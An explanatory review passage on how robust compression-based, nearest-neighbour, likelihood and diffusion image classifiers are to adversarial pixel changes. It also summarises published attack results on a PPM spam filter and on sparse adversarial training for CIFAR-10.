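The choice of block size can greatly change the estimate. *Algorithmic Probability-guided Supervised Machine Learning on Non-differentiable Spaces* (2019), the preprint of the 2021 paper, gives the example of describing 11110000 when 00001111 is already known. If each string is a single block of eight digits, the estimate is 25.19 bits, as if the known string were no help. With blocks of one, two or four digits, the estimate is zero. The preprint conjectures that no general method can find the best block size, and treats it as a setting to tune on the data.

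### A better estimate of complexity might not be more robust

Coarse conditional BDM can exceed the limit that applies to K. The CTM table comes from about 492 billion halting runs, so a pattern produced by only one of them would have a value of about 39 bits. A flip that replaces one such block with another could in principle shift the margin by over 70 bits, because coarse BDM counts them as different blocks even though they are nearly identical.

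The preprint acknowledges that this measure behaves more like entropy than like algorithmic information. The 2021 team later found the coarse version inadequate for identifying an automaton's starting row and switched to the stronger one. A low vulnerability count for coarse BDM is therefore only weak evidence for an argument about K.

*Tighter Bounds for Algorithmic Complexity Estimation* proposes a new version of BDM that can describe one block, or the program that generates it, by its difference from another. If the estimator recognised single-pixel changes, a block with one flipped pixel could add a few bits to the estimate instead of its full CTM value. The proposal is still theoretical, and finding the best set of descriptions is NP-hard, so no fast exact method is likely to exist.

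Such a measure would also bring the classes closer together. The paper's example is rules 90 and 91, which differ in a single outcome. Their pictures can look very different, but given the program for one rule, the program for the other takes little extra information to describe. The same is true of rules 236 and 237. The measure would therefore penalize the flipped pixel less, but it would also penalize using the wrong rule less. Whether the classifier became more robust would depend on which penalty fell further.

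### One flip in LZ77

Gzip and the PNG image format build on a method called LZ77, which replaces repeated stretches of data with references to earlier copies. LZ77 reads the data from left to right and divides it into phrases. Each phrase is the longest stretch that has already appeared, plus one new character. The copy may overlap the stretch it comes from, so a single phrase can cover many repeats of a pattern.

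Here is a row of 16 pixels, before and after the tenth one flips from 1 to 0:

| | Pixels | Phrases | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0110011001100110 | 0, 1, 10, 011001100110 | 4 |
| After | 0110011000100110 | 0, 1, 10, 011000, 100110 | 5 |

Before the flip, the last phrase copies the opening pattern to the end. After the flip, the copy stops at the changed pixel, and a new phrase covers the rest.

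A flip can also affect later phrases, because each one that copies a stretch containing the changed pixel may break in two. Akagi and colleagues proved that this is the worst case, so a single edit can at most double the number of phrases, and they constructed strings for which it nearly does. In LZSS, a common variant, replacing one character can triple the number.

For several flips, the doubling rule would allow the number of phrases to grow by a factor of 2^*k*, where *k* is the number of flips. In *The k-bit Sensitivity of LZ77*, Bathie, Lagarde and Zemmari (2026) proved a much lower limit of 3*C* + 4*k* phrases, where *C* is the number of phrases in the original. For 20 phrases and five flips, that is 80 instead of 640. The limit is close to the best possible, since they also found strings that reach nearly 3*C* + *k*.

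They found that highly compressible strings are the most sensitive, which fits the earlier comparison of orderly and random strings. For very long strings with few edits, the largest possible growth factor is about 3 if the string compresses extremely well, 2 in a middle range and 1 if it compresses poorly. But the thresholds between these ranges apply only to long strings. With 1,024 pixels and one flip, a string would need more phrases than it has pixels to meet the condition for a growth factor close to 1.

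### One-bit catastrophes

Some other compressors have no such safe limit. LZ78, which GIF uses in modified form, builds a dictionary in which each new phrase extends an earlier one by a single character. An extra character at the start can shift the boundaries of the first few phrases, which changes the dictionary and therefore all the later phrases.

Lagarde and Perifel (2017), in *Lempel-Ziv*, proved that adding a single bit to the front of a string can ruin its compression. They constructed an infinite string whose compressed size, as a share of its length, tends to zero, but stays above a fixed positive level once the bit is added. This answered an open question known as the "one-bit catastrophe". They also proved that it can't happen to a string that compresses well enough to begin with. Akagi and colleagues later showed that replacing a character inside a string, which is closer to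 flipping a pixel, can also be catastrophic, increasing the number of LZ78 phrases by a factor of the order of *n*^(1/4) for a string of length *n*.

The compressor bzip2 uses the Burrows-Wheeler transform, which rearranges a text so that identical characters tend to be grouped in runs. Fewer runs mean better compression. Akagi and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Giuliani and others that adding one character at the front of a text can multiply the number of runs by a factor on the order of log *n*. But if the text ends with a unique end marker, the extra character adds at most two runs.

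These growth rates are for specially constructed strings, so they don't predict what would happen to a 32 × 32 picture of a digit. They do show that compressors differ too much to support a general claim about their robustness. Akagi and colleagues suggest that a good approximation of K should change only slightly after one edit. Even LZ77 doesn't meet this standard in the worst case, because one edit can add on the order of √*n* phrases, while K changes by only about log *n* bits.

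### From file sizes to labels

These limits concern the compressed size of one file, but a classifier's label depends on differences between the sizes of several. The limits therefore don't show that a compression-based classifier using LZ77 would be the most robust.

Suppose an image needs 20 phrases when it follows an example of a 7 and 22 when it follows an example of a 1. The doubling limit doesn't rule out a change of label, because it allows the count for the 7 to rise to about 40, and a rise to 23 would be enough if the count for the 1 stayed at 22.

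An increase in compressed size can also be harmless. In the earlier NCD example with a 7 and a 1, if a flip adds two bytes to the compressed size of the new image and of each joined file, both distances stay the same. A flip is dangerous when it changes the compressed size of one joined file more than the other.

An attacker might cause such an uneven change by exploiting the way LZ77 divides an image into phrases. Suppose the classifier compresses the image after each reference in turn. If the flipped pixel is in the middle of a long copy from the correct reference, the copy breaks and the description gets longer. With the rival reference, the same pixel might be the new character at the end of a phrase, where the copy failed to match. In a black-and-white image, a pixel has only two possible values, so flipping that one always lets the copy continue for at least one more pixel. The copy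 might then continue much further and save a phrase. The best target is therefore a pixel whose flip breaks a copy from the correct reference and extends one from the rival, much as the best flip against BDM destroys a block in one centre and creates a block in another.

Real gzip is harder to predict because it matches whole bytes and then gives common symbols shorter codes. Changing one pixel can alter those codes for the entire file, and rounding the compressed size to whole bytes can hide or exaggerate the effect.

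The general theory of NCD can't resolve such small differences either. Vitányi and colleagues state that, with a well-behaved compressor, NCD satisfies the rules for a proper distance up to errors of order (log *n*)/*n*. An ideal compressor needs about log *n* bits to encode one flipped pixel. Dividing by a file size proportional to *n* gives an effect of the same order as those errors.

### Is NCD resistant to noise?

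Two results on random noise appear to contradict each other. Manuel Cebrián and others titled their 2007 paper *The normalized compression distance is resistant to noise*. But *Interpretable Measures of Conceptual Similarity by Complexity-Constrained Descriptive Auto-Encoding* (Achille, Ver Steeg and colleagues, 2024) proves that two slightly noisy copies of the same simple picture have almost the largest possible normalized compression distance (NCD) if the picture has enough pixels.

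*Evaluating the Impact of Information Distortion on Normalized Compression Distance* (Granados, Cebrián and colleagues, 2007) explained how NCD groups files after uniform random noise has altered them. Grouping depends mainly on which files are nearest to which, so it can work even when all the distances are large.

Achille and colleagues look at the distance itself. They start with a simple picture *s* of *D* pixels and make two copies, flipping each pixel of each copy with probability *p*. Random noise can't be compressed below *H(p)* bits per pixel, where *H* is the entropy, so each copy takes about *K(s) + D·H(p)* bits to describe. Describing both together takes *K(s) + 2D·H(p)*, since they share the picture but not the noise. Putting these into the NCD formula gives

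*NCD = D·H(p) / (K(s) + D·H(p))*

As *D* grows, the noise outweighs the picture and the distance approaches 1.

To see what this does to a classifier, suppose that *s* takes 200 bits to describe, and compare one noisy copy with another and with an equally noisy copy of an unrelated 200-bit picture:

| Pixels | Share flipped | NCD to the same picture | NCD to the unrelated picture |
|---|---|---|---|
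| 1,024 | 1% | 0.29 | 1 |
| 1,024 | 10% | 0.71 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 0.998 | 1 |

The same picture is nearer in all three cases, so an ideal nearest-neighbour classifier would get them all right. It is nearer by 200 bits each time, but NCD makes this difference look smaller because it divides by a total that is mostly noise. However, a classifier that accepted only matches below a distance of 0.5 would fail in the second and third cases.

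Errors made by real compressors can change the ranking. In the million-pixel case, each noisy copy takes about 81,000 bits, or 10 kilobytes, and only 200 of those bits, or 25 bytes, are useful. The number of bytes a compressor wastes could easily differ by more than 25 from one pair of files to another. NCD's resistance in practice therefore depends on whether the compressor's errors are smaller than the information the files share.

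In a practical example, Achille and colleagues gave one print two different paper textures, a change most people would consider unimportant. Using the JPEG XL compressor, they estimated the NCD between the two versions at 97.1%. The compressor couldn't handle two images together, so they used a lower bound for the joint size.

The type of noise also matters. Granados and colleagues distorted 14 classic English books and measured how well NCD grouped them by author. When they replaced words with random characters, the grouping got worse as they replaced more words. When they replaced the most common words with asterisks, the grouping stayed about as good as before, and improved slightly at 80% and 90% replacement. Random characters add information that the compressor has to record, while asterisks remove information. A flipped pixel in an orderly picture is more like a random character because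 it adds information.

We can't conclude much about a one-pixel attack from either result. Flipping one pixel in a 1,024-pixel image adds about 10 bits, compared with 83 for noise that flips 1% of the pixels. For the 200-bit picture, the ideal NCD between the original and the altered copy would be only about 0.05. But an attacker chooses which pixel to flip rather than flipping one at random.

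## What happened when compression-based and similar classifiers were attacked on purpose?

The clearest deliberate attack on a compression-based classifier targeted a spam filter and got every message through. Among image classifiers that share some feature with compressors, results depend heavily on whether an attacker chose the changes to fool that particular classifier. Nearest-neighbour matching withstands nearly four times as many random pixel changes as a neural network, but hardly any more when the changes are chosen to fool it. A classifier with a separate model for each digit did much better, though only on handwritten digits.

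### Random noise in spam

Spammers constantly alter their messages to get past filters, so compression-based classifiers faced deliberate evasion in email well before anyone tested them on pixels. In *Spam Filtering Using Statistical Data Compression Models*, Bratko, Cormack and colleagues (2006) built one compression model from spam and another from legitimate email, then labelled each new message according to which model compressed it better.

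One of the two compressors was prediction by partial matching (PPM). It predicts the next character by looking at the last few, counting which characters followed them in the training text, and turning those counts into probabilities. A character that never followed them still gets a small reserved probability. On a large public collection of emails, with the filters set to block one legitimate message in 1,000, the two compressors missed 1.2% and 1.8% of the spam, while six established filters missed 2.6% to 6.9%.

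Spammers often misspell words on purpose, which defeats a filter that looks up whole words. A compressor can still recognise the undamaged fragments. To test this, Bratko and colleagues took the SpamAssassin collection, a public set of emails, and replaced a randomly chosen 5%, 10% or 20% of the characters with other random characters. They then compared the compressors with Bogofilter, a word-based filter.

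At 20% damage, when the messages were practically illegible, the compressors still performed respectably. Their advantage over Bogofilter was largest when the researchers removed all the headers except the subject line, leaving the filters only damaged text. With the headers in place, PPM did slightly better at 5% damage than on clean messages. The researchers suspect that the noise gave more weight to the undamaged headers.

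The researchers concluded that spammers should find compression models difficult to defeat. But their test used random characters, and a spammer can choose characters to evade the filter. The 2021 pixel test has the same limitation.

### An attack on the code length

Burago and Lowd (2015), in *Automated Attacks on Compression-Based Classifiers*, attacked a PPM filter using the same email collection. Their attack appends text to the end of the spam message without changing the original text.

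The filter's decision is a sum over characters:

*score = Σ log₂ (probability under the spam model / probability under the legitimate model)*

Each probability depends on the preceding characters (three in the main experiment). A positive total means spam. (Burago and Lowd divide the total by the message's length, which doesn't affect its sign.) The attacker therefore needs to add characters with negative terms until the total falls below zero.

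Burago and Lowd tried three ways of finding such text. The most efficient works as follows:

1. The program joins sample emails to the end of spam messages and records which of the joined texts pass the filter.
2. For every run of three characters, it measures how often each character comes next, separately for the texts that passed and the texts that the filter blocked.
3. It keeps only the characters that were more common in the texts that passed, and gives each a probability in proportion to the difference.
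4. It generates text from these probabilities, one character at a time, and stops when the spam message passes.

Here is an invented example for the characters that follow "the":

| Next character | Share in texts that passed | Share in blocked texts | Difference | Probability in the attack text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 50% | 70% | −20 points | 0% |
| r | 35% | 20% | +15 points | 75% |
| y | 15% | 10% | +5 points | 25% |

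A program that imitated legitimate email would write a space here half the time, because a space is the most common next character. The attack writes only characters that help it get past the filter, so it never writes a space here, because a space is even more common in the blocked texts.

The collection contained 6,046 messages, and the filter mislabelled about 2% of those in the test set. The attack succeeded on every spam message that the filter had recognised. It lengthened them by 11% on average, with a median of 8%, although the paper's introduction gives 11% as the median. Adding text that only imitated legitimate email lengthened messages by 99% on average and failed 0.16% of the time. When the filter and the attack both used the previous ten characters instead of three, the average addition fell from 11% to 7%, so the extra context didn't help the filter.

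The small size of the additions is more impressive than the perfect success rate. The program could add up to 20 times the length of the original message, and if the added text favours the legitimate class even slightly per character, enough of it will outweigh any spam.

The attacker also had a large advantage because it learned from the same sample of emails the filter had trained on. When the attacker had only about 1% of the collection, the same method had to add 52% to the median message. However, the filter also had less training data in that test, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from the attacker knowing less.

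A compression filter whose models adapt as they process each message might also have resisted longer. Bratko and colleagues got their best results with such models, in which repeated patterns count for less and less. Burago and Lowd appear to have attacked a filter with fixed models. Adapting would make repeated phrases in the attack text less effective, though an attacker could respond by varying the text.

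### From messages to pixels

The same approach could work on an image classifier with one probability model per class. The attacker would calculate how much each flip changes the difference in code length and make the most damaging flips first.

Suppose the model of sevens gives a pixel a 99% chance of being black, and the model of ones gives it a 1% chance. If the pixel is black, encoding it takes almost no bits as part of a 7 and 6.6 bits as part of a 1. Flipping it to white reverses this, so the margin in favor of 7 shrinks by about 13.3 bits. If neither model ever gives a probability above 90% or below 10%, no flip can shrink the margin by more than about 6.3 bits. A classifier whose models give very extreme probabilities can therefore be fragile, because a single pixel has more influence on the result.

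This calculation treats the pixels as independent. In a model like PPM, flipping a pixel also changes the number of bits needed to encode later pixels that use it as context. With three pixels of context, one flip could change the number of bits for four pixels. Gzip has no such table of probabilities, so the attacker could instead try each flip and compare the compressed sizes.

The spam attack's success rate doesn't apply to pixel attacks, because appending text is much easier than flipping pixels. An image has a fixed size, so the attacker has to replace existing evidence instead of diluting it. The limit on changes is also tighter. An 11% change to a 1,024-pixel image would mean altering about 113 pixels.

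### How far can one pixel move a nearest neighbour?

Classifiers based on normalized compression distance usually give an image the label of its nearest example, and the 2021 classifier uses the nearest class centre. Some of their robustness might therefore come from nearest-neighbour matching, whatever the distance measure.

With ordinary straight-line distance, it's easy to calculate how much one pixel can matter. Take the squared distance from the image to an example of another class, and subtract the squared distance to an example of its own class. If the attacker changes one pixel by δ, this gap changes by

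*2δ × (pixel in own example − pixel in other example)*

All pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so changing one pixel can shrink the gap by at most 2. If the nearest 7 is at a squared distance of 40 and the nearest 1 is at 65, the gap is 25, and changing 12 pixels cannot make the classifier label the 7 as a 1. This still holds if the attack changes which 7 or which 1 is nearest, because the limit applies to every pair of examples.

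The formula also implies that the most effective attack changes the pixels where the two examples differ most, moving them towards the example of the wrong class. Successful attacks should therefore tend to produce a mixture of two digits.

Compressed file sizes have no comparable limit. A nearest-neighbour classifier that uses gzip could be more fragile than one that uses straight-line distance, even if both store the same examples.

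### One model for each digit

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) tested nearest neighbours and their own new classifier, analysis by synthesis (ABS), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*. ABS has ten variational autoencoders, one per digit, each trained to turn a short list of hidden numbers into an image of its digit.

To classify an image, the program asks how well each digit's model can redraw it. It tries 8,000 random settings of the hidden numbers and improves the best one in 50 small steps. The cost for each digit is roughly

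*squared difference between the image and the drawing / 2σ² + a penalty for unusual hidden numbers*

where σ is a fixed constant. The digit with the lowest cost wins, after a small adjustment in one version. This cost is in effect a code length, with one part for describing a clean digit and another for correcting the pixels it gets wrong. ABS is therefore a compression-based classifier in the broad sense, though it never produces a compressed file.

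An autoencoder normally finds the hidden numbers in a single step, using a second network called an encoder. Schott and colleagues used the encoder only in training, because an attacker could fool it like any other network. At test time, they used the slower search instead.

ABS also uses squared differences, so changing one pixel can shrink the gap between two digits' squared differences by at most 2, just as with nearest neighbours. This assumes that the drawn pixels stay between 0 and 1 and that the search finds the best drawing. If ABS is more robust, it must usually start with a wider gap. One likely reason is that a stored 7 has its writer's quirks, while ABS's model of sevens can draw a 7 to match the image.

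### Random pixels and chosen pixels

Schott and colleagues developed the Pointwise Attack to fool classifiers by changing only a few pixels. It turns random pixels black or white until the label changes. It then restores the original pixels one at a time, keeping each restoration only if the label stays wrong, until it can restore no more. The attack needs only the final label, so it works on every type of classifier.

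They also measured how much random black and white noise it took to change the label without this second stage. The table gives the median number of changed pixels, out of 784. The "binary" versions turn every pixel fully black or white before classifying the image.

| Classifier | Random noise | Best attack |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 44 | 9 |
| Binary convolutional network | 44 | 11 |
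| Nearest neighbour | 161 | 10 |
| ABS | 182.5 | 22 |
| Binary ABS | 158.5 | 36 |

Nearest neighbours withstood 10 changes under the best attack, and the network withstood 9. Under random changes, the figures were 161 and 44, so a test using only random noise would have greatly overstated the advantage of nearest neighbours.

This is a serious problem for the 2021 claim, because the thirteenfold difference behind it was also measured with random damage, and the 2021 classifier also assigns images to the nearest reference. The MNIST result shows that this kind of advantage can disappear, but it doesn't prove that the 2021 classifier's advantage would.

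The nearest-neighbour classifier was 96.9% accurate on unaltered digits. The best conventional method in the survey by Hurwitz and colleagues had the same accuracy, which supports the guess that it was also nearest neighbours.

### What thresholding adds

Thresholding makes each pixel fully black or white, here by setting values below 0.5 to 0 and the rest to 1. It requires no theory of complexity, but a compressor that accepts only black-and-white images applies it automatically. Comparing such a compressor with a network that receives grey images would give the compressor a hidden advantage.

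Schott and colleagues measured how large that advantage is under each budget. The table gives accuracy on unaltered digits, then accuracy when the attacker may change 12 pixels by any amount, every pixel by up to 0.3, or the whole image by an L2 distance of up to 1.5.

| Classifier | Unaltered | L0: 12 pixels | L∞: 0.3 | L2: 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 99.1% | 19% | 0% | 8% |
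| Binary convolutional network | 98.5% | 38% | 64% | 3% |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 34% | 22% | 53% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 78% | 8% | 80% |
| Binary ABS | 99.0% | 82% | 77% | 39% |

Under the L∞ budget, thresholding raised the network's accuracy from 0% to 64%. This is because an attacker who can add only 0.3 to a black pixel can't get it past 0.5, so thresholding erases the change. The attacker can push only grey pixels across the threshold, and these are mostly at the edges of strokes.

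Thresholding doesn't stop an attacker from changing a pixel from 0 to 1. With it, the network's accuracy under attack still rose from 19% to 38%, but the median number of pixels needed to fool it rose only from 9 to 11. Part of this gain may have come from the attacker no longer being able to choose grey levels.

Under the L2 budget, thresholding slightly reduced robustness, because a black pixel then needs to rise only to 0.5 to count as white. An L2 budget of 1.5 is enough to flip nine black pixels to 0.5, but only two if they have to rise to 1.

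Adding thresholding to ABS had a similar effect. Accuracy rose from 8% to 77% under L∞ and from 78% to 82% under L0, but fell from 80% to 39% under L2. Thresholding therefore explains most of Binary ABS's resistance to faint changes, but very little of its resistance to pixel attacks. Binary ABS also had slightly adjusted weights for each digit, so thresholding may not explain all of the differences.

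The images in the 2021 experiment were already black and white, so thresholding gave neither classifier an advantage. Thresholding does matter when that comparison is repeated on photographs or handwritten digits.

### How strong is the evidence for ABS?

The two versions of ABS, which label images by something very close to description length, have the best L0 results in the table. This is probably the most encouraging evidence for the general idea behind the 2021 claim. When attacks could change up to 12 pixels, ABS was 78% accurate and Binary ABS 82%, compared with 34% for nearest neighbours and 19% for the plain network.

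The true figures are probably lower. Schott and colleagues designed an attack specifically for ABS, which moves the image in steps of 1% towards the drawing of the strongest rival digit, but they report its results only for L2. Their L0 figures come from random noise and the Pointwise Attack, neither of which uses any knowledge of how ABS works. Going by the formula for squared differences, an obvious improvement would be to change the pixels where the two digits' drawings differ most.

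A comparison with people also suggests that the attack may have missed smaller changes. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), which re-examines thirteen published defences, cites evidence that changing 25 pixels can be enough to make people read an MNIST digit differently. Changing Binary ABS's answer supposedly took a median of 36 pixels. A classifier could resist such changes better than a person, but a weak attack seems a more likely explanation.

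Schott and colleagues also calculated a minimum L2 change needed to fool ABS, which averaged 0.69 across the test images. This minimum holds for any attack, assuming the search finds the best drawings. But turning one pixel from black to white is an L2 change of 1, so on a typical image the guarantee doesn't rule out an attack that changes a single pixel this way.

ABS also works poorly on photographs. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, it was 54% accurate before any attack. Schott and colleagues say that their simple version, with one autoencoder per class, doesn't scale efficiently to more classes or more complex images.

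### A likelihood classifier that ignored the likelihood

A 2019 classifier by Yingzhen Li and others resembles ABS but turned out to be much weaker. Like ABS, it uses variational autoencoders to score an image under each class. At test time, it still uses the encoder, draws ten random sets of hidden numbers per class, and combines four terms into a score. One term measures how well the model redraws the image, and another measures how well a separate network can predict the label from the hidden numbers.

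*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* reports that only the label-prediction term mattered, because the others, including the redrawing error, hardly varied from class to class. The decision therefore depended on an ordinary network's prediction and had little to do with how briefly the image could be described under each class.

Once the attackers knew this, they ignored the other three terms and used a standard gradient attack on the one that mattered. They also averaged over 100 random draws instead of ten, so that the altered images would still fool the classifier when the draws changed. Accuracy fell below 5% on both MNIST (L∞ budget of 0.3) and CIFAR-10 (L∞ budget of 8/255).

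The randomness had made the classifier look stronger than it was. Standard attacks had limited success against it, but it mislabelled the same unaltered image 5% to 10% of the time over repeated runs. An attacker could resubmit a picture until the classifier made a mistake.

The paper leaves open whether these attacks would work on ABS. The main weakness doesn't seem to apply, because ABS has no label-prediction term and no encoder at test time. But anyone testing a compression-based classifier should first check which part of its score determines the label. If a gzip classifier's labels depended mostly on file headers and rounding, for example, an attacker could target those.

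### Scores that jump

Compressed sizes tend to change in jumps, which makes gradient attacks useless. A network design called k-Winners-Take-All is built to have similar jumps. Each layer keeps only its largest values (the top 10% in the version tested) and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values survive, so the output jumps and the gradient is accurate only over a very short distance.

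The attack in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly altered copies of the image at every step, which smooths out the jumps and reveals the overall slope. On CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 8/255, the designers had reported 13.1% accuracy under attack for the basic network and 50% for a version trained on attacked images. The attack reduced these to 0% and 0.16%.

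A compressor has no gradient to average, but an attacker could average its scores. For example, the attacker could make many copies of an image, flip random pixels in each, and compare the average margin of the copies where a given pixel was flipped with the average margin of the rest. This would reveal pixels with a consistent effect even if each measurement was noisy.

### Diffusion classifiers

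More recent likelihood-based classifiers use diffusion models, the type of network behind many image generators. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from pictures. To classify a photograph, a program adds noise to it and has the model estimate that noise once for each possible label. The program then chooses the label with the smallest average error. This error approximates the negative log-likelihood, so it is also a rough code length.

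*Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023) presents this kind of classifier as a way to resist attacks. Unlike ABS, diffusion models can handle photographs. But randomness is a problem again, because an attack that succeeds with one sample of noise may fail with the next.

A related design shows how much this can distort results. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) feeds the internal values of a diffusion model to a small conventional classifier and reports good robustness without training on attacked images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) found that this approach's robust accuracy drops substantially when the attack averages over the random noise.

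That design doesn't compare the errors for different labels, so the result isn't direct evidence against classifiers that do. But it means that a high robust accuracy for any diffusion classifier deserves little trust unless the attack averaged over the noise. The 2025 tests also used L2 and L∞ budgets, and in the MNIST results, robustness within those budgets was a poor predictor of resistance to pixel attacks.

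### Is Brain Programming immune?

*Brain Programming is Immune to Adversarial Attacks* (Ibarra-Vazquez, Olague and colleagues, 2021) makes the boldest claim of robustness for an unconventional image classifier. Brain Programming doesn't measure description length, but like the algorithmic-probability classifier, it comes from a search through symbolic structures instead of gradient training, and attackers have no ready-made gradient to use.

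The program starts with 30 random sets of formulas. Each formula combines simple image operations, such as adding two colour channels, smoothing, or finding edges. Separate formulas handle orientation, colour and shape, and further ones combine the results. A support vector machine uses the strongest responses, as a list of numbers, to assign the label. The program then exchanges parts between the most accurate sets of formulas and mutates them, for up to 30 generations.

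The researchers tested the classifier on artworks. For each type, such as drawings or sculptures, it had to distinguish that type from unrelated background images. They compared it with four neural networks and an older computer-vision method.

The researchers made most of the adversarial images to fool the four networks rather than Brain Programming, because the fast gradient sign method they used needs a gradient. They then tested every classifier on these images, which is called a transfer attack. The table gives the accuracy on Japanese colour engravings at the strongest setting, where each colour value could change by 32 out of 255.

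| Classifier | Unaltered | Made for AlexNet | Made for VGG | Made for ResNet18 | Made for ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.7% | 17.2% | 93.6% | 94.2% | 94.0% |
| VGG | 99.4% | 96.5% | 6.1% | 97.2% | 96.0% |
| ResNet18 | 96.4% | 89.1% | 89.5% | 10.7% | 87.0% |
| ResNet101 | 99.9% | 98.9% | 98.4% | 98.6% | 54.5% |
| Brain Programming | 89.9% | 89.8% | 89.6% | 89.8% | 90.2% |

Each network did badly on the images made for it and fairly well on the rest. Images made for the other three networks lowered AlexNet's accuracy by only about one percentage point, so AlexNet would also look almost immune if it were judged, like Brain Programming, only on images made for other models. The table has no results for images made for Brain Programming, which would be the most likely to expose any weakness.

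Transfer attacks worked better on some other types of art. On paintings, images made for ResNet101 lowered VGG's accuracy from 93% to 45%, while Brain Programming fell only from 100% to 95.65%. So Brain Programming seems to resist other classifiers' adversarial images better than some networks do. The paper's statement that its predictions changed by less than 2% isn't quite right, since this drop is over four points. The drop was identical at all five attack strengths, which suggests that something other than the attack caused it, perhaps the way the researchers processed the images.

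The adversarial patches, small printed-looking squares placed on the picture, were also generated using the networks. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *A Deep Genetic Programming Based Methodology for Art Media Classification* (Olague, Ibarra-Vázquez and colleagues, 2020), had the same limitation because all its adversarial images were created on AlexNet.

The 2021 paper includes one test that seems to have targeted Brain Programming directly, because it lists a separate running time for each classifier and mentions a Matlab version of the attack, the language used for Brain Programming. This attack used differential evolution, like the original one-pixel attack, but could change 10,000 pixels. It changed Brain Programming's label on at most 4% of the images in any category, compared with 20% to 78% for the networks.

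The search was very small for such a large problem. Describing 10,000 pixels takes 50,000 numbers, and the program made only about 1,500 guesses (50 candidates over 30 generations). Su and colleagues allowed up to about 40,000 guesses to find five numbers. The result was therefore probably close to random noise, which Brain Programming's smoothing steps are well suited to reduce.

The researchers also changed one pixel in each of 100 images, and none of the classifiers, including the networks, changed its label. Resisting a one-pixel attack on these large images therefore doesn't distinguish Brain Programming from an ordinary network.

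A proper test would start from the evolved formulas, which an attacker could read. Some permitted operations, such as dividing one colour channel by another, can be extremely sensitive when the divisor is close to zero. The classifier also keeps only the strongest responses, so an attacker could look for a few pixels to change that would create new strong responses and displace the genuine ones.

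## How far can neural networks be hardened against pixel attacks?

The network in the 2021 comparison had no defence against pixel changes, and training against them greatly improves resistance. On CIFAR-10 photographs, an attacker who can change 20 pixels fools an undefended network on nearly every image, but the best-tested hardened network still labels about 55% correctly. The hardened network is about four percentage points less accurate on unaltered images, and training it takes many times more computation. Compressing images before classifying them with a network gives much weaker protection, and the main tests of this method used faint changes to the whole image rather than large changes to a few pixels.

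### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training teaches a network to label attacked images correctly. Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, write it as a problem with two levels:

*min over θ of the average over i of ( max over δᵢ of loss(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ) )*

Here θ is the network's weights, *xᵢ* is a training image and *δᵢ* is a change within the budget. On the inner level, an attack program searches for the change to each image that raises the loss the most. On the outer level, the training program adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. After each adjustment, the attack program uses the new weights to attack the next batch of images, because changes that fooled the old network may not fool the new one.

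A network trained against an attack learns to resist only the changes that attack can find. For example, Zhong and Liu trained a network against PGD₀, an older sparse attack (one that changes few pixels). The network was 61.1% accurate when PGD₀ changed 20 pixels of each test image, but 4.5% accurate against a stronger set of attacks with the same pixel limit.

### Why resisting faint changes isn't enough

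Most adversarial training limits the L∞ or L2 size of the perturbation, usually to 8/255 for L∞ or 0.5 for L2 on CIFAR-10. Turning one pixel from black to white is an L∞ change of 1, about 32 times the limit, and an L2 change of about 1.7, more than three times the limit. Training within either limit therefore never includes such a change.

Training against faint changes can even encourage a classifier to rely on a few pixels. For example, a picture might have a margin of 0.5 under both the evenly weighted linear scorer described earlier (the "spread" scorer) and a "narrow" scorer that gives a single pixel a weight of 1 and ignores the rest.

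| Scorer | Every pixel changes by 0.1 | One pixel changes by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | Total shifts by 1.024, label changes | Total shifts by 0.01, label holds |
| Narrow | Total shifts by 0.1, label holds | Total shifts by 1, label changes |

Training against faint changes would favour the narrow scorer, which is the one that a one-pixel attack can overturn.

Real networks are more complicated, but they too resist some kinds of attack better than others. Schott and colleagues found that the leading L∞-trained network for MNIST was still highly susceptible to L0 and L2 attacks. On CIFAR-10, L∞ training helps against pixel attacks, but the benefit shrinks quickly as the attacker changes more pixels.

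### Training against sparse attacks

Zhong and Liu built an attack fast enough to use inside the training loop. It represents a change as a set of pixel positions and a set of new colours. At each step, it uses the gradient to adjust the colours and update a score for every pixel, then changes only the pixels with the highest scores. If the chosen pixels stay the same for too long without fooling the network, it draws new scores at random. The training program runs 20 of these steps on every batch.

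Two training methods use the attack. sAT trains the network only on the attacked images. sTRADES also uses the unaltered images and trains the network to give similar outputs for both versions of each image.

To measure robust accuracy, they ran two versions of their gradient attack and a gradient-free random search, and counted a network as fooled on an image if any of the three succeeded. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10, with a range where they tested several networks of one kind.

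| Training | Clean accuracy | 10 pixels | 15 pixels | 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 93.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L∞ | 84.6–92.4% | 22.6–25.0% | 11.3–13.0% | 5.3–6.7% |
| L2 | 89.8–95.2% | 30.6–43.8% | 13.8–25.5% | 4.9–14.1% |
| L1 | 76.2–80.7% | 43.2–45.9% | 28.0–29.0% | 16.8–16.9% |
| sAT | 80.9–86.4% | 57.4% | 37.6% | 36.2% |
| sTRADES | 89.8–90.3% | 71.6% | 63.7% | 61.7% |

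(L1 is the sum of the sizes of all the changes. These networks trained with an L1 budget of 12, enough to turn four pixels from black to white, which may be why they did better than the L∞ and L2 networks. Zhong and Liu trained separate sAT and sTRADES networks for each number of pixels. Some of the L∞ and L2 networks are also much larger than the others, so small differences in clean accuracy mean little.)

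Much of sTRADES's success comes from training against a larger pixel budget than the one used in the test. When the training attack could change 20 pixels, the network was 34.0% accurate under a 20-pixel attack. Raising the training budget to 120 pixels increased this to 61.7%, but a budget of 200 pixels reduced it to 55.5%. A larger budget probably helps because the training attack has only 20 steps, and allowing it to change more pixels partly makes up for the short search.

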